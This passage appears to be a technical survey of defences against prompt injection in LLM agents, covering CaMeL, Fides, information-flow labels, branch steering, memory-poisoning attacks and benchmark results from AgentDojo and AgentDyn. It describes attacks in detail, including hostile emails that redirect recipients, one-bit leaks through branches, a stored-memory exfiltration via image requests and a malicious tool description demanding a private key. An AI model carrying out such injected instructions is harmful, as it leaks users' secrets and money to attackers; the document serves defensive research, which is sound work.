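Unlike a list of calls, a program can repeat a step for every item in a list or include a condition, such as sending a different message if the calendar is empty. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the resulting protection, control-flow integrity, as the guarantee that an agent follows only a plan fixed by the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data may determine which of the program's branches runs, but can't add a new one. An attacker who makes a busy calendar look empty can therefore trigger the message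 for empty calendars. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering, and it is a bigger problem for agents that work through a screen.

A program fails at tasks when the planner could not predict the necessary steps. For example, the planner can prepare for an empty calendar, but not for a notice in the calendar that the schedule has moved to an unfamiliar system.

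The schedule request has the same outcome whether the system uses a fixed plan, two models or a written program. If the planner already had the boss's address, an attacker can't change the recipient, because the planner chose it before the calendar was read. But the body of the email has to come from the calendar, so an attacker could make it leave out a meeting, invent one or ask the boss to approve a payment.

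A different request can reverse which parts are safe. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes an agent asked to send a meeting reminder to whoever wrote the user's latest email. That email contains an injected request for a cancellation note instead. An ordinary agent obeyed it and sent a cancellation. A planner that began by writing a program set the subject and body in advance and used a reader only to extract the sender's address, so the reminder went out as intended. The body is safe here, but a hostile email could still change the recipient by making the reader return a different address. In each case, the safe parts are the ones the planner could fill in without reading anything.

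### What CaMeL adds

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, addresses the parts that remain exposed. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The planner writes its program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls, and the program can call the reader model like any other function. The interpreter also tags every value with its sources and its readers, which here means the people allowed to see it.

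CaMeL calls these tags capabilities. Unlike Hardy's tickets, they describe a piece of data, but both help with the confused-deputy problem. Before each tool call, the interpreter gives the call, its inputs and their tags to a policy, a short Python function that allows or denies the call. This makes CaMeL's interpreter a gate, unlike Willison's controller, which runs whatever the planner requests.

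Nikolaou and colleagues give an example in which the user wants to tell Bob about a meeting at 3pm. The program reads the messages in a team channel, has the reader find Bob's email address in them and sends a message to that address. Anyone in the channel could have written the text containing the address, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient would block the call. This would stop an attacker who has posted a false address for Bob, but also an honest user whose only record of Bob's address is in that channel.

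No single rule about email suits every task. Costa and colleagues suggest requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted content, which would allow the schedule and block Garby and colleagues' reminder. The policy in Garby and colleagues' example requires a trusted subject and body but accepts any recipient, so it would block the schedule and allow the reminder. Requiring everything to be trusted would block both.

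The tag for permitted readers protects secrets even when the recipient is genuine. If the calendar includes a medical appointment that only the user may see, the summary inherits that restriction, and a confidentiality policy would block sending it to the boss. The user may want this, but it could be a nuisance if the summary omits the appointment, because the tag would still apply.

Because the program exists before anything runs, code can also check it in advance. Nikolaou and colleagues consider a security team with a rule that nobody may cut a computer off from the network without approval. CaMeL applies its policies only when the program reaches each call, so a program with no approval step could do a long investigation and then fail at the end. Their extension, CaMeLoT, translates the program into a simplified model of all the paths it could take and checks the rule on every path. If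 a path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT describes that path to the planner, which can repair the program. Because of the simplification, CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe program.

### How much CaMeL costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. Later measurements are less favourable. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, in which a coordinating agent delegates work on industrial equipment to four specialised agents. Running every agent under CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

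They had set no policies on data, so refusals can't explain the loss. Most failures happened because the planner committed to a program before seeing the data and couldn't add a step when the data showed one was needed. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned something similar. The planner's program didn't account for this substitution, so it continued with the wrong data.

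Some of the potential loss is easier to avoid. A planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before the tool runs, so it needs a specification of the output's format. Peters-Gill and colleagues added one to every tool description, which a developer has to do only once.

Policies reduce usefulness further. Garby and colleagues report that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves its completion rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Their own agent, which always enforces its rules, did about as well as CaMeL without checks, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. But its rules are somewhat less strict than CaMeL's, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from a better design. Garby and colleagues also found cases in which CaMeL's interpreter leaves a value marked as public although it depends on a secret, so a policy that relies on that mark can't catch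 the leak.

### When one agent instructs another

The protection of control flow can fail when several agents work together, even if each one runs under CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinator got information about job applicants from a database agent and asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. A hostile instruction in the database had no effect on the programs that the coordinator and the database agent were running. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the notification agent, whose planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

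Their remedy is to split every request between agents into an instruction, which must not depend on anything a tool returned, and a set of named values, which the receiving planner can pass on but not read. In a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, they made 949 attacks on each of the five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and none with the split requests. On AssetOpsBench, the split lowered completion by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

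GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so this test can't show whether CaMeL made it safer.

### Removing the user's own words

The two-model and program designs rely on the user's request being trustworthy, which is reasonable for a personal assistant but not for a public chatbot. In the context-minimization design, the software removes the request from the model's context once it is no longer needed. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to talk it into a huge discount. The model first turns the message into a database query for current offers. The software then deletes the message, and the model writes its reply using only the query and its results.

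The customer can still influence which query runs, and an instruction might survive if the query contains free text. The reply can't address anything the query left out, such as a worry about fuel costs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for a medical chatbot that passes on a summary of the patient's symptoms instead of the patient's own words. A summary restricted to a form without free text can't carry an injection, but it works only if the symptoms fit the form.

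### Choosing a design

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply their designs to ten products. One is a furniture shop's chatbot, which answers questions and can file returns or cancel orders. If product reviews are left out, all its information comes from the company, so the main danger is the customer's message. An attacker might trick a customer into pasting text that makes the chatbot leak the customer's data, or a prankster might get it to say something embarrassing and post a screenshot.

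The shop could use a classifier that accepts only messages about furniture, but an attacker can put a furniture question and something else in the same message. A menu is stricter because code compares each message with a list of approved requests and runs one only if the match is close enough. This turns away customers with a reasonable request that nobody anticipated. If a model phrases the answers, the software can remove the customer's message before the model sees it. The shop still needs an ordinary login to stop one customer from cancelling another's order.

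For an assistant that screens résumés, the attackers are applicants, and they control documents that somebody has to read.

| Design | What a hostile résumé can do | What the recruiter gets |
|---|---|---|
| One model reads all the résumés together | Promote itself and discredit rivals | Rankings, answers and comparisons, but perhaps for only a few dozen résumés |
| A search ranks résumés by similarity to the job requirements | Promote itself | A ranking by similarity only |
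| A separate model scores each résumé | Promote itself | A ranking by any criteria |
| A planner writes a summary with blanks, and separate readers supply the facts | Supply false facts about its author | A written comparison, if the planner's template is good |

The separate scoring models look like the best choice for most recruiters. They can apply any criteria, and the remaining attack gains an applicant little more than lying on an ordinary résumé would. Adding free-form summaries of the top candidates would bring back much of the danger. A hostile applicant could tailor a résumé to the public job advertisement, reach the shortlist and then influence what the summarising model wrote about everyone on it.

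The email assistant is harder to protect. Its user is trustworthy, but it has to read messages from strangers and then act. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think its choice of actions should very rarely depend on untrusted text, so writing a plan or program first would reduce its usefulness little. Costa and colleagues' classification of AgentDojo's tasks supports this for office work, since only 5% of the workspace tasks require the planner to see the data before it chooses its actions.

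But a fixed choice of actions protects less here than it does for the schedule. If the user asks the assistant to tell regular collaborators about a holiday, the program has to get the recipients from the mailbox, so the planner can't fix them in advance. If the user asks it to reply to an email with the information the sender wants, the sender's text determines what the assistant looks for. Without causing any action outside the plan, a hostile sender could make the assistant find confidential material and hide it in the reply in characters the user can't see. A policy could block information that the sender isn't already allowed to see, but it would also block many honest replies, because people usually ask for information they don't have.

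## Labels that decide what data may influence

A gate needs a record of who may read each piece of text in a reply so that it can block one containing information the recipient isn't allowed to see. It also needs a record of who could have influenced a payment request so that it can block one arranged by a stranger. Information-flow control, an idea from the 1970s, tracks both by attaching a label to every piece of data, much like CaMeL's tags, and working out a new label for anything derived from that data. The gate then compares labels without interpreting the text. Costa and colleagues' planner, Fides, applies this method to agents.

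### How labels combine

An integrity label records how far to trust a piece of data. The simplest version has two values, trusted and untrusted. A confidentiality label records who may see the data. It can have two values, public and secret, or list the permitted readers.

Labels are ordered from less to more restrictive. Trusted comes below untrusted, public comes below secret, and a list of readers comes below any shorter list drawn from it. When software combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both.

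- trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted. A summary of the user's notes and a stranger's email could contain something the stranger planted.
- {A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}. Person D may not read the first document and person A may not read the second, so only B and C may read a text based on both.

For lists of readers, the join keeps only the people on both lists. Costa and colleagues note that an integrity label can also list the people who might have written the data. The join then keeps everyone on either list, because any of them could have affected the result. For example, {A, B, C} and {B, C, D} give {A, B, C, D}.

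A full label covers both confidentiality and trustworthiness, and some pairs of labels can't be ranked. A private medical letter from a trusted source is more confidential than a public web page but also more trustworthy, so neither label is more restrictive. Their join is untrusted and secret, the most restrictive label.

### What one untrusted email does

In the tracking loop that Costa and colleagues describe, the planner's conversation also has a label, the join of the labels of all its messages. The user's request normally makes this label trusted and public at the start. Whatever the planner writes next takes the conversation's label, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input influenced a language model's output.

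Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague. Anyone can email the user, so the emails are untrusted. Once they enter the conversation, it becomes untrusted too, as does every tool call the planner requests from then on. This is usually called taint. A gate that requires trusted calls will block the agent from sending the summary, even if all three emails are harmless. It will also block later calls that have nothing to do with the emails, because the conversation stays labelled as untrusted.

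Fides avoids the taint by checking each tool result field by field and storing in variables only the fields that would make the conversation's label more restrictive. The planner receives the names of those variables instead of their contents. For an email, the planner might receive the actual date but only variable names for the subject and body.

| Step | Conversation of an ordinary planner | Conversation of Fides |
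|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | Trusted | Trusted |
| A tool fetches the emails | Untrusted, because the planner reads them | Trusted, because the planner receives only names |
| A model writes the summary | Untrusted, because the planner writes it | Trusted, because the reader writes it and code hides it |
| The planner asks to send it | Untrusted, so the gate refuses | Trusted, so the gate can permit the call |

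The summary is still untrusted. Fides labels the call and its inputs separately, so the decision to send a message can be trusted even when the message's contents are untrusted. If the planner reads a hidden value, that value's contents taint the conversation.

A poor decision can still pass the label check, because the labels record only what could have influenced it. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a password if any recent bank transaction looks suspicious. Fides showed the planner the trusted amounts and dates but hid the untrusted descriptions. The planner changed the password because one amount was high, without checking what the transaction was for. The gate correctly allowed the change because no untrusted text had influenced the choice.

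### Two rules for the gate

Costa and colleagues build their policies from two basic rules:

- **Trusted action:** a consequential call may go ahead only if the call and all its inputs are trusted.
- **Permitted flow:** data may go out through a channel only if everyone who will receive it is on the data's list of permitted readers.

Under the second rule, the agent could send a text labelled {B, C} to B but not to A. A hostile email could still inject instructions that make the agent send that text to B, but the rule limits the damage because nobody receives anything they weren't already allowed to read.

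The first rule stops injected actions, but it lets the user send a secret to anyone, on the assumption that a trusted request is intentional. Requiring both rules gives the strongest protection but blocks the most work. Costa and colleagues chose a combination for each tool in their tests. The agent could send an email if either the recipients were permitted readers or the call was trusted, but it could add people to a calendar event only if both conditions were met.

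### Acting on a yes or no

Some tasks require the planner to learn something from untrusted text before it can choose an action. Suppose the user wants the agent to check the latest emails and create a calendar event if one of them asks for a meeting. Fides's design handles this with a restricted question, much like Willison's fixed categories:

1. The planner asks the reader whether there is a meeting request and specifies a yes-or-no answer. Software prevents the reader from producing anything else.
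2. The planner reveals the answer to itself.
3. If the answer is yes, the planner asks the reader to extract the date, time and participants, which stay hidden.
4. The planner requests a calendar event with the hidden details as inputs.

The answer is still untrusted, but its label also records its type. Types are also ordered by how much information they can carry, from a yes or no, to a choice from a fixed list, to free text. A policy can let a consequential action depend on an untrusted yes or no but not on untrusted free text. Costa and colleagues consider this reasonable because the stranger controls only one bit, which is unlikely to be enough for an injection.

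In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) object that one bit can be enough to steer the planner into a harmful branch. A false yes in the meeting example only creates an unwanted event, but if the user asks the agent to pay a supplier once the supplier's email confirms delivery, a false yes costs the user money. The attacker doesn't need to insert an instruction, because the user has already given one.

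Both arguments can be right, but about different requests. The argument for acting on one bit applies when the user could accept every action the request makes possible, whichever one a stranger selects. The objection applies when one of those actions does harm if the condition is false, and a stranger can make the reader answer falsely. Ordinary requests include both kinds, so a policy based only on an answer's type is too crude, because the risk depends on what the answer is used to decide.

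Several answers together also carry more than one bit. Ten yes-or-no answers can select any of 1,024 combinations. Garby and colleagues address a related problem, in which one endorsement leads to another. Their code permanently marks each endorsed value and anything computed from it, then blocks any further endorsement of marked values. They have not yet precisely defined the property this is meant to guarantee.

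Experiments have only partly tested the dispute. Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of the version of Fides they ran on AgentDojo, because most of the tasks didn't need them. Seip and colleagues' attacks all failed against both their own system and an earlier CaMeL-based agent with restricted answers. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) gives the objection more support. It introduces COBRA, a defence that constrains the branches an agent can take, and tests it with several sets of attacks. COBRA blocked them all, but when the researchers switched off the protection that a set was designed to test, attacks in that set succeeded. On harmless tasks, COBRA kept 97% of the usefulness of an ordinary two-model agent, which suggests that guarding branches need not reduce usefulness much.

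### Checking a value against something the attacker can't change

Types help even less when the planner needs a value such as an email address, because an impostor's address has the same type as a colleague's. Seip and colleagues wrote 78 tasks in which an attacker substitutes a value of the right type, such as a lookalike address or a malicious copy of a software project. Against an unprotected agent using the model Qwen3.8-27B, 43.6% of these attacks succeeded at least once in three tries.

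One alternative is to endorse a value only after comparing it with trusted evidence. Suppose the user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds the name "termcolor" in a forum post. A component that hasn't seen this name uses trusted sources, such as the planner's own knowledge, to work out what name to expect. Ordinary code then checks whether the two match. Asking a second model whether the name looks right would be weaker, because a hostile value could include text that persuades the model to accept it. With the comparison, an attacker can cause a genuine value to be rejected but can't get a false one accepted.

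None of the attacks succeeded against this system, but it needs a reliable source to check against. Seip and colleagues accept the code-hosting site GitHub as a reference because some tasks would otherwise be impossible, even though its users write most of its content. If a user asks for a laptop that meets a certain condition, the seller's description may be the only evidence that a laptop qualifies.

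### What the proof covers

Costa and colleagues prove that their tracking loop can enforce explicit secrecy. This property concerns two versions of the user's data, d₁ and d₂, that differ only in their secrets. If g is the combined effect of the tool calls the agent makes when run on d₁, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) must have the same public part. An outsider must see no difference when exactly the same calls are replayed on d₂.

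Fides does not guarantee non-interference, which is a stronger property. Non-interference requires the public results to match even though the agent runs separately on each version and may choose different calls.

Suppose an agent reads a private diary and books a public meeting room only if the user is free. The booking contains nothing from the diary, and replaying it would give the same result whatever the diary said, so explicit secrecy holds. But anyone who sees the booking can infer that the user is free, so non-interference fails. To guarantee non-interference, the gate would have to forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive. Their proof also treats the model as deterministic and leaves out clues such as timing.

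### A leak that passes every label check

An attacker can exploit this gap on purpose. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, uses Isabelle, a proof assistant like Lean, to test definitions of security on 25 small example agents. One of them leaks a secret although every value has a correct label:

1. The planner's program gives the reader the user's private notes and an email from an attacker, and asks a question about them.
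2. If the answer is 1, the program sends the attacker the number 1. Otherwise it sends 0.
3. Both numbers were in the program from the start, so both have public labels and the gate permits either message.
4. The email makes the reader answer 1 exactly when the notes say 1.

The attacker learns the contents of the notes, although no private value left the system. Restricting the reader to a yes-or-no answer would not help, because the attack needs only one bit.

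Dongol compares this agent with a harmless one, whose user has told it to send the user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. A good definition should accept the calendar reply and reject the leak.

| Definition | Calendar reply the user wanted | Leak through a branch |
|---|---|---|
| Non-interference | Rejects | Rejects |
| Explicit secrecy | Rejects | Accepts |
| Relative security | Accepts | Rejects |

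Dongol favours a definition called relative security, which compares the real agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan behind the same gate but never obeys injected instructions. A leak counts against the real agent only if no email could have made the reference agent reveal the same difference. The calendar reply passes because a legitimate meeting request would have made the reference agent send the same reply.

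Relative security can be too permissive. If the plan lets strangers check whether they have guessed a password, an injected agent that sends them the whole password still satisfies the definition. This is because the strangers could already tell any two passwords apart by guessing one of them.

It also covers only secrets. In one AgentDojo attack, an instruction hidden in a bill tells the agent to pay the attacker a fixed sum as well. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) points out that the extra payment reveals nothing, so it satisfies a definition based on secrecy. It does violate a definition based on integrity, because the plan contains one payment and the agent makes two.

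One way to close the leak is to give every step in a branch the label of the condition that led to it. Sending a 1 would then count as private, because the decision to send it depended on the notes. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to do this, which Dongol did not model. Refusals can also leak information. If a call succeeds only when the user has a certain private setting, an attacker who sees the call refused learns the setting.

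### From 152 successful attacks to none

In Costa and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, policy checks cut successful injections against the ordinary planner from 152 to none. Fides also let none through, while a defence that asked the model to discard unnecessary tools at the start let through 20. The security therefore comes from the checks. Hiding data, as Fides does, recovers some of the work the checks would otherwise block, and it raised the average completion rate by about 8 percentage points.

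The result depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack targeted it, so the labels could not miss an attack in the test. A company has no list of future attacks, so it would have to infer labels from other evidence. It might assume, for example, that only the sender and recipients may read an email, although someone may have shared it more widely. Dongol's example of a source that looks trustworthy but isn't is a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders. If a label wrongly marks hostile text as trusted, the gate cannot detect the error.

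The policies also have to be correct. In these tests, the rule for bank transfers checked whether the decision to pay was trusted but did not check the inputs' labels. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the planner can pass on a hidden account number from the bill, and the rule permits the payment even if an attacker wrote the number. Applying the trusted-action rule in full would prevent this, but it would also block payment of genuine bills.

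AgentDojo still scored three attacks on Fides as successful with the checks on, but Costa and colleagues inspected and excluded them. Across all the planners, the excluded cases included calls that the gate had in fact blocked and actions that the policy allowed, such as adding an event with no participants to the user's own calendar. Other attacks only changed the wording of an answer, for instance to praise a particular hotel, which could mislead a user but wasn't covered by any policy. The result of zero successful attacks therefore means only that no attack broke the policies, and an attack could still do harm without breaking them.

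Costa and colleagues assume that the user, the models, the standing instructions and the tool descriptions are all trustworthy. But Dongol analyses a reported attack in which a malicious tool's description told the agent to hand over a private key. Treating descriptions as untrusted would stop this, but an agent reads them before anything else, so the gate would have to withdraw most of the agent's tools before work began.

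A proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried. Dongol proves that injections add no new leaks, whatever the plan, if the gate permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. This is Fides's trusted-action rule applied to the whole conversation. The theorem doesn't cover usefulness, and it assumes that each injection requests a single call, that when the model obeys doesn't depend on secrets, and that the attacker can't see timing or refusals.

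### When the agent remembers

Labels are harder to manage when an agent keeps information from one request to the next. In 2024 a security researcher showed that a web page could make ChatGPT save an instruction in its long-term memory. In later conversations, that instruction made ChatGPT send the user's messages to the attacker through image requests.

Dongol models this as a gate that switches images off when the agent reads a web page and back on when a new conversation starts. The attack works because the gate counts the stored memory as trusted. Counting it as untrusted would stop the attack, but every conversation in this model begins by loading the memory, so images would always be off.

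A less drastic option is to label each stored item separately. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that does this. For each request, the planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs. After the plan runs, the software stores each result's value, label, and description. Later planners receive only the descriptions, which earlier planners wrote without seeing the results. A plan can retrieve a stored value, but the value keeps its original label.

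For example, a user asks the agent on Monday to find and save an invoice from Acme, and on Tuesday to pay it. The planner is told that an invoice is available and writes a plan to retrieve and pay it, but never receives any hostile instruction the invoice contains. The account number is still labelled untrusted on Tuesday, so the software rejects the plan before any step runs, whether the number is genuine or was written by an attacker.

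SPA also gives each step in a branch the label of the branch's condition, so it would reject the leaking program in Dongol's example. Because this check happens before the program runs, the rejection doesn't depend on what the notes say and so reveals nothing about them.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, on AgentDojo and on a version that splits each task into two to five successive requests.

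| Test | Labels enforced | Tasks completed without attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | No | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single requests | Yes | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Successive requests | No | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Successive requests | Yes | 35.3% | 0.2% |

On single requests, writing the plan first stopped almost all of the 949 attacks. Enforcing the labels stopped the last four but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. On successive requests with labels enforced, AgentDojo counted at least two attacks as successful even though SPA had rejected the plan.

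Memory caused little of the loss. With labels enforced, later plans retrieved an earlier result in 89.9% of the cases where one was needed and available. Most of the lost tasks failed because the plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted inputs, as in the invoice example. Girrens and Wang suggest labelling individual fields, setting separate requirements for each input, or endorsing values after an explicit check.

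The benefit of hiding stored values from later planners is less clear. When Girrens and Wang showed the planner those values and enforced no labels, only 0.6% of attacks succeeded. But they call this a weak test of delayed attacks, because the injected instructions mainly targeted the request in which the agent first read them.

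## Tasks that cannot be planned before the data are read

In the invoice example, the planner could list the right actions in advance: retrieve the invoice and pay it. For some other requests, nobody can do this before reading the data. Costa and colleagues give a precise test that separates the two kinds of request, and it predicts many of the tasks that their agent can no longer complete when a gate enforces its policy.

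### One sequence for every mailbox

Costa and colleagues describe a task by the user's request, the available tools, and a set D of states the data might be in when the agent starts, such as all the mailboxes the user might have. For each starting state d, let S(d) be the set of action sequences that solve the task. A sequence contains the tool calls and the final reply, but not the queries to the model. The task is data-independent if

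⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, where the intersection runs over every d in D.

A task is data-dependent if no single sequence of calls solves it for all possible data. A call may refer to an earlier result by name, so the sequence can stay the same even when the contents of that result differ.

Suppose a user asks an agent to forward the three latest emails to a colleague. Two calls are enough for any mailbox:

1. Fetch three emails and store them as EMAILS.
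2. Send EMAILS to the colleague.

A planner that only passes on names can do this under a gate that requires trusted decisions. When an ordinary planner makes the same two calls, the gate blocks the second because the emails have tainted the conversation.

If the user wants a summary instead, the planner adds a call between those two that has the reader summarise EMAILS and stores the answer as SUMMARY. The three calls are the same whatever emails the mailbox contains, even though the wording of the summary depends on them.

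Now suppose the user wants a calendar event only if one of the emails asks for a meeting. If none does, the agent should stop after reading them. If Alice asks to meet on Friday at 3pm, the agent should create an event. No single sequence of actions is right in both cases, so the task is data-dependent.

The table shows how the main designs perform when the gate checks whether the decision to act was trusted but not where the inputs came from.

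| Design | Forward three emails | Summarise and forward them | Create an event if someone asks to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Planner that passes names, no reader | Done | Impossible | Impossible |
| The same planner with a reader whose answers stay hidden | Done | Done | Impossible |
| Fides with yes-or-no answers | Done | Done | Done, if the policy accepts an untrusted yes |
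| Complete program written first, with a reader | Done | Done | Done, if the policy accepts an untrusted condition |

The last row shows that a data-dependent task can sometimes be planned in advance. A program that creates an event only if the reader finds a meeting request contains both of the sequences above, but whoever writes the email determines which one runs.

Whether a task counts as data-independent also depends on the tools. If one tool both found meeting requests and booked them, the calendar request would take a single call and so would count as data-independent. Strangers would have as much influence as before, but inside the tool, where neither the planner nor the gate would detect it.

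### A fifth of AgentDojo

AgentDojo has only one starting state per task, and every solvable task passes the test when there is only one state. Costa and colleagues therefore had to judge by hand which of its 97 tasks would need different actions if the data changed.

| Setting | Fixed sequence, no reader needed | Fixed sequence with a reader | Data-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 19 | 19 | 2 (5.0%) |
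| Travel | 0 | 18 | 2 (10.0%) |
| Banking | 3 | 6 | 7 (43.8%) |
| Slack | 4 | 8 | 9 (42.9%) |
| Total | 26 | 51 | 20 (20.6%) |

These counts follow from the percentages Costa and colleagues report. Their list of individual tasks puts one Slack task in two categories and includes a banking task that doesn't exist, so the total of 20 is approximate.

In one travel task, the user asks about a Paris hotel and wants a room booked if its rating is above 4. In Costa and colleagues' example, Fides fetches the hidden reviews, has the reader check the rating, reveals the answer "true" to itself and books the room. With policy checks on, the gate would block the booking, because the tested version made no exception for yes-or-no answers.

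Banking has more data-dependent tasks because its users often ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Those instructions might be to schedule a new payment or to change the user's personal details, and the planner can't know which until someone reads the file.

### Refusals the policy intends and mistakes the planner makes

Under the policies in these tests, a perfect planner could complete every data-independent task, while the gate should stop the data-dependent ones. Fides should therefore complete no more than the share of tasks that are data-independent. The table compares this limit with the 2025 results for two OpenAI models from 2024, without attacks.

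| Setting | Ceiling under the policy | GPT-4o, no gate | GPT-4o, Fides with policy | o1, no gate | o1, Fides with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 95.0% | 75.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 90.0% | 70.0% | 41.0% | 82.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 56.2% | 98.8% | 52.5% | 96.2% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 57.1% | 93.3% | 47.6% | 87.6% | 54.3% |

With GPT-4o, the average falls from 84% without a gate to 50% for Fides with its policies on. Costa and colleagues inspected the failures and concluded that most were intended. Their classification supports this for banking and Slack, where Fides comes close to the ceiling, but not for workspace or travel. Fides failed about 16 of the 40 workspace tasks and about 12 of the 20 travel tasks, although only two tasks in each setting are data-dependent.

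The rest are mostly the model's mistakes. In one Slack task, the user named the channel, but the planner requested a list of all channels anyway. The list was untrusted, so the gate blocked the next step. In other tasks, the planner mixed up its variable names.

A stronger model makes fewer of these mistakes. With o1, Fides averages 61% under its policies, 11 points more than with GPT-4o and 16 points more than an ordinary o1 planner behind the same gate. In banking it reaches the ceiling exactly, and a better model should not raise that figure much because the remaining failures are refusals that the policy is meant to produce.

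Turning on the policy checks lowered Fides's average more with the better model, by about 17 points with o1 compared with about 11 with GPT-4o. A weak planner fails many tasks before it reaches a step the checks would block, so some of the tasks they would have stopped have already failed and don't add to the drop.

Luck also affects the scores. None of the travel tasks can be done without reading hidden text, yet GPT-4o completed 43% of them when it had no reader. Costa and colleagues attribute such successes to guesses and gaps in AgentDojo's scoring. In one banking task, the user wanted to know the price of a New Year's gift, and the planner picked the only payment dated 1 January without seeing what it was for. Without a reader, o1 completed 2% of the travel tasks, probably because it stopped when it lacked information instead of guessing.

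Results for agents that write a complete program first also vary widely with the model. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) quotes CaMeL's travel scores as 1.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 74.3% with OpenAI's o4-mini. The tasks were the same, so they can't explain the gap. Banking scores for CaMeL and the paper's own system, TACIT, stay between 53% and 63% with both models.

### When every plan has to change

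A benchmark in which four-fifths of the tasks have a fixed solution favors designs that fix the plan in advance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) instead has 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub code management and daily life that all require the agent to revise its plan as it works. An average task takes 7.1 steps across 3.2 applications, compared with 3.5 steps and 1.4 applications in AgentDojo. Combining the tasks with 28 attacker goals gives 560 attack cases.

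Every task also includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, which the agent must find and follow to succeed. When an agent tries to pay more than $500, for example, the bank tells it to verify the account with a one-time code sent by email. The user never mentioned a code, so a planner that sees only the request has no reason to plan a step to find one.

An agent that ignores all instructions in tool results loses little usefulness in AgentDojo, where few of those instructions help the user. But Li and colleagues argue that on real websites, most such instructions are harmless and many are necessary.

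Some messages are harder to classify. When an agent tries to upload code that conflicts with someone else's changes, one AgentDyn message tells it either to download the latest version first or to force the upload and overwrite the existing version. The message is genuine and both options would clear the error, but forcing the upload could destroy a colleague's work.

Where an instruction appears also matters. AgentDojo puts attacks in the main text of a friendly person's website, while AgentDyn puts them in places outsiders can plausibly reach, such as an advertising banner. An official button and a hostile advertisement can therefore be on the same page, and a system that gives the whole page one label would have to trust both or block both.

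Li and colleagues tested 12 models and ten defences. These are the results with GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model:

| Defence | How it works | Completed, no attack | Completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as untrusted | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
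| ProtectAI | Classifier that looks for injections | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | Classifier that looks for injections | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | Classifier that looks for injections | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Meta SecAlign | Model trained to resist injections | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| Tool Filter | Model discards unneeded tools at the start | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | Program written before any data are read | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
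| Progent | Rules on tool use, which a model updates | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Initial plan, with a model judging departures from it | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the 12 models. Tool Filter failed for a similar reason. It discarded tools that looked irrelevant to the request but that the agent needed later. Progent's rules became less accurate as the number of tools grew, and over a long task they eventually blocked almost everything useful. DRIFT did best among the defences that restrict actions, but it still cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half.

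Defences that don't fix a plan in advance can also fail on these tasks. Two of the classifiers failed to distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones and discarded both. PromptGuard2 let the agent work normally until an attack appeared, then discarded the whole tool result, including the information the agent needed.

CaMeL's score of zero shows that a fixed program can't handle these tasks, but not how much ordinary work it would fail to do, because Li and colleagues chose only tasks that require replanning. Many agents had also been stopping to ask the user for confirmation, so Li and colleagues told them to finish without asking. The results therefore exclude any help a person might have given.

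A gate that uses labels might allow some of these tasks. If the request for a one-time code comes from the bank's system, a developer could label it trusted and let the planner read it. The planner could then add the missing step without influence from a stranger, although it would still need a safe way to get the code out of the mailbox. Instructions in a colleague's email or on an unfamiliar website would remain a problem.

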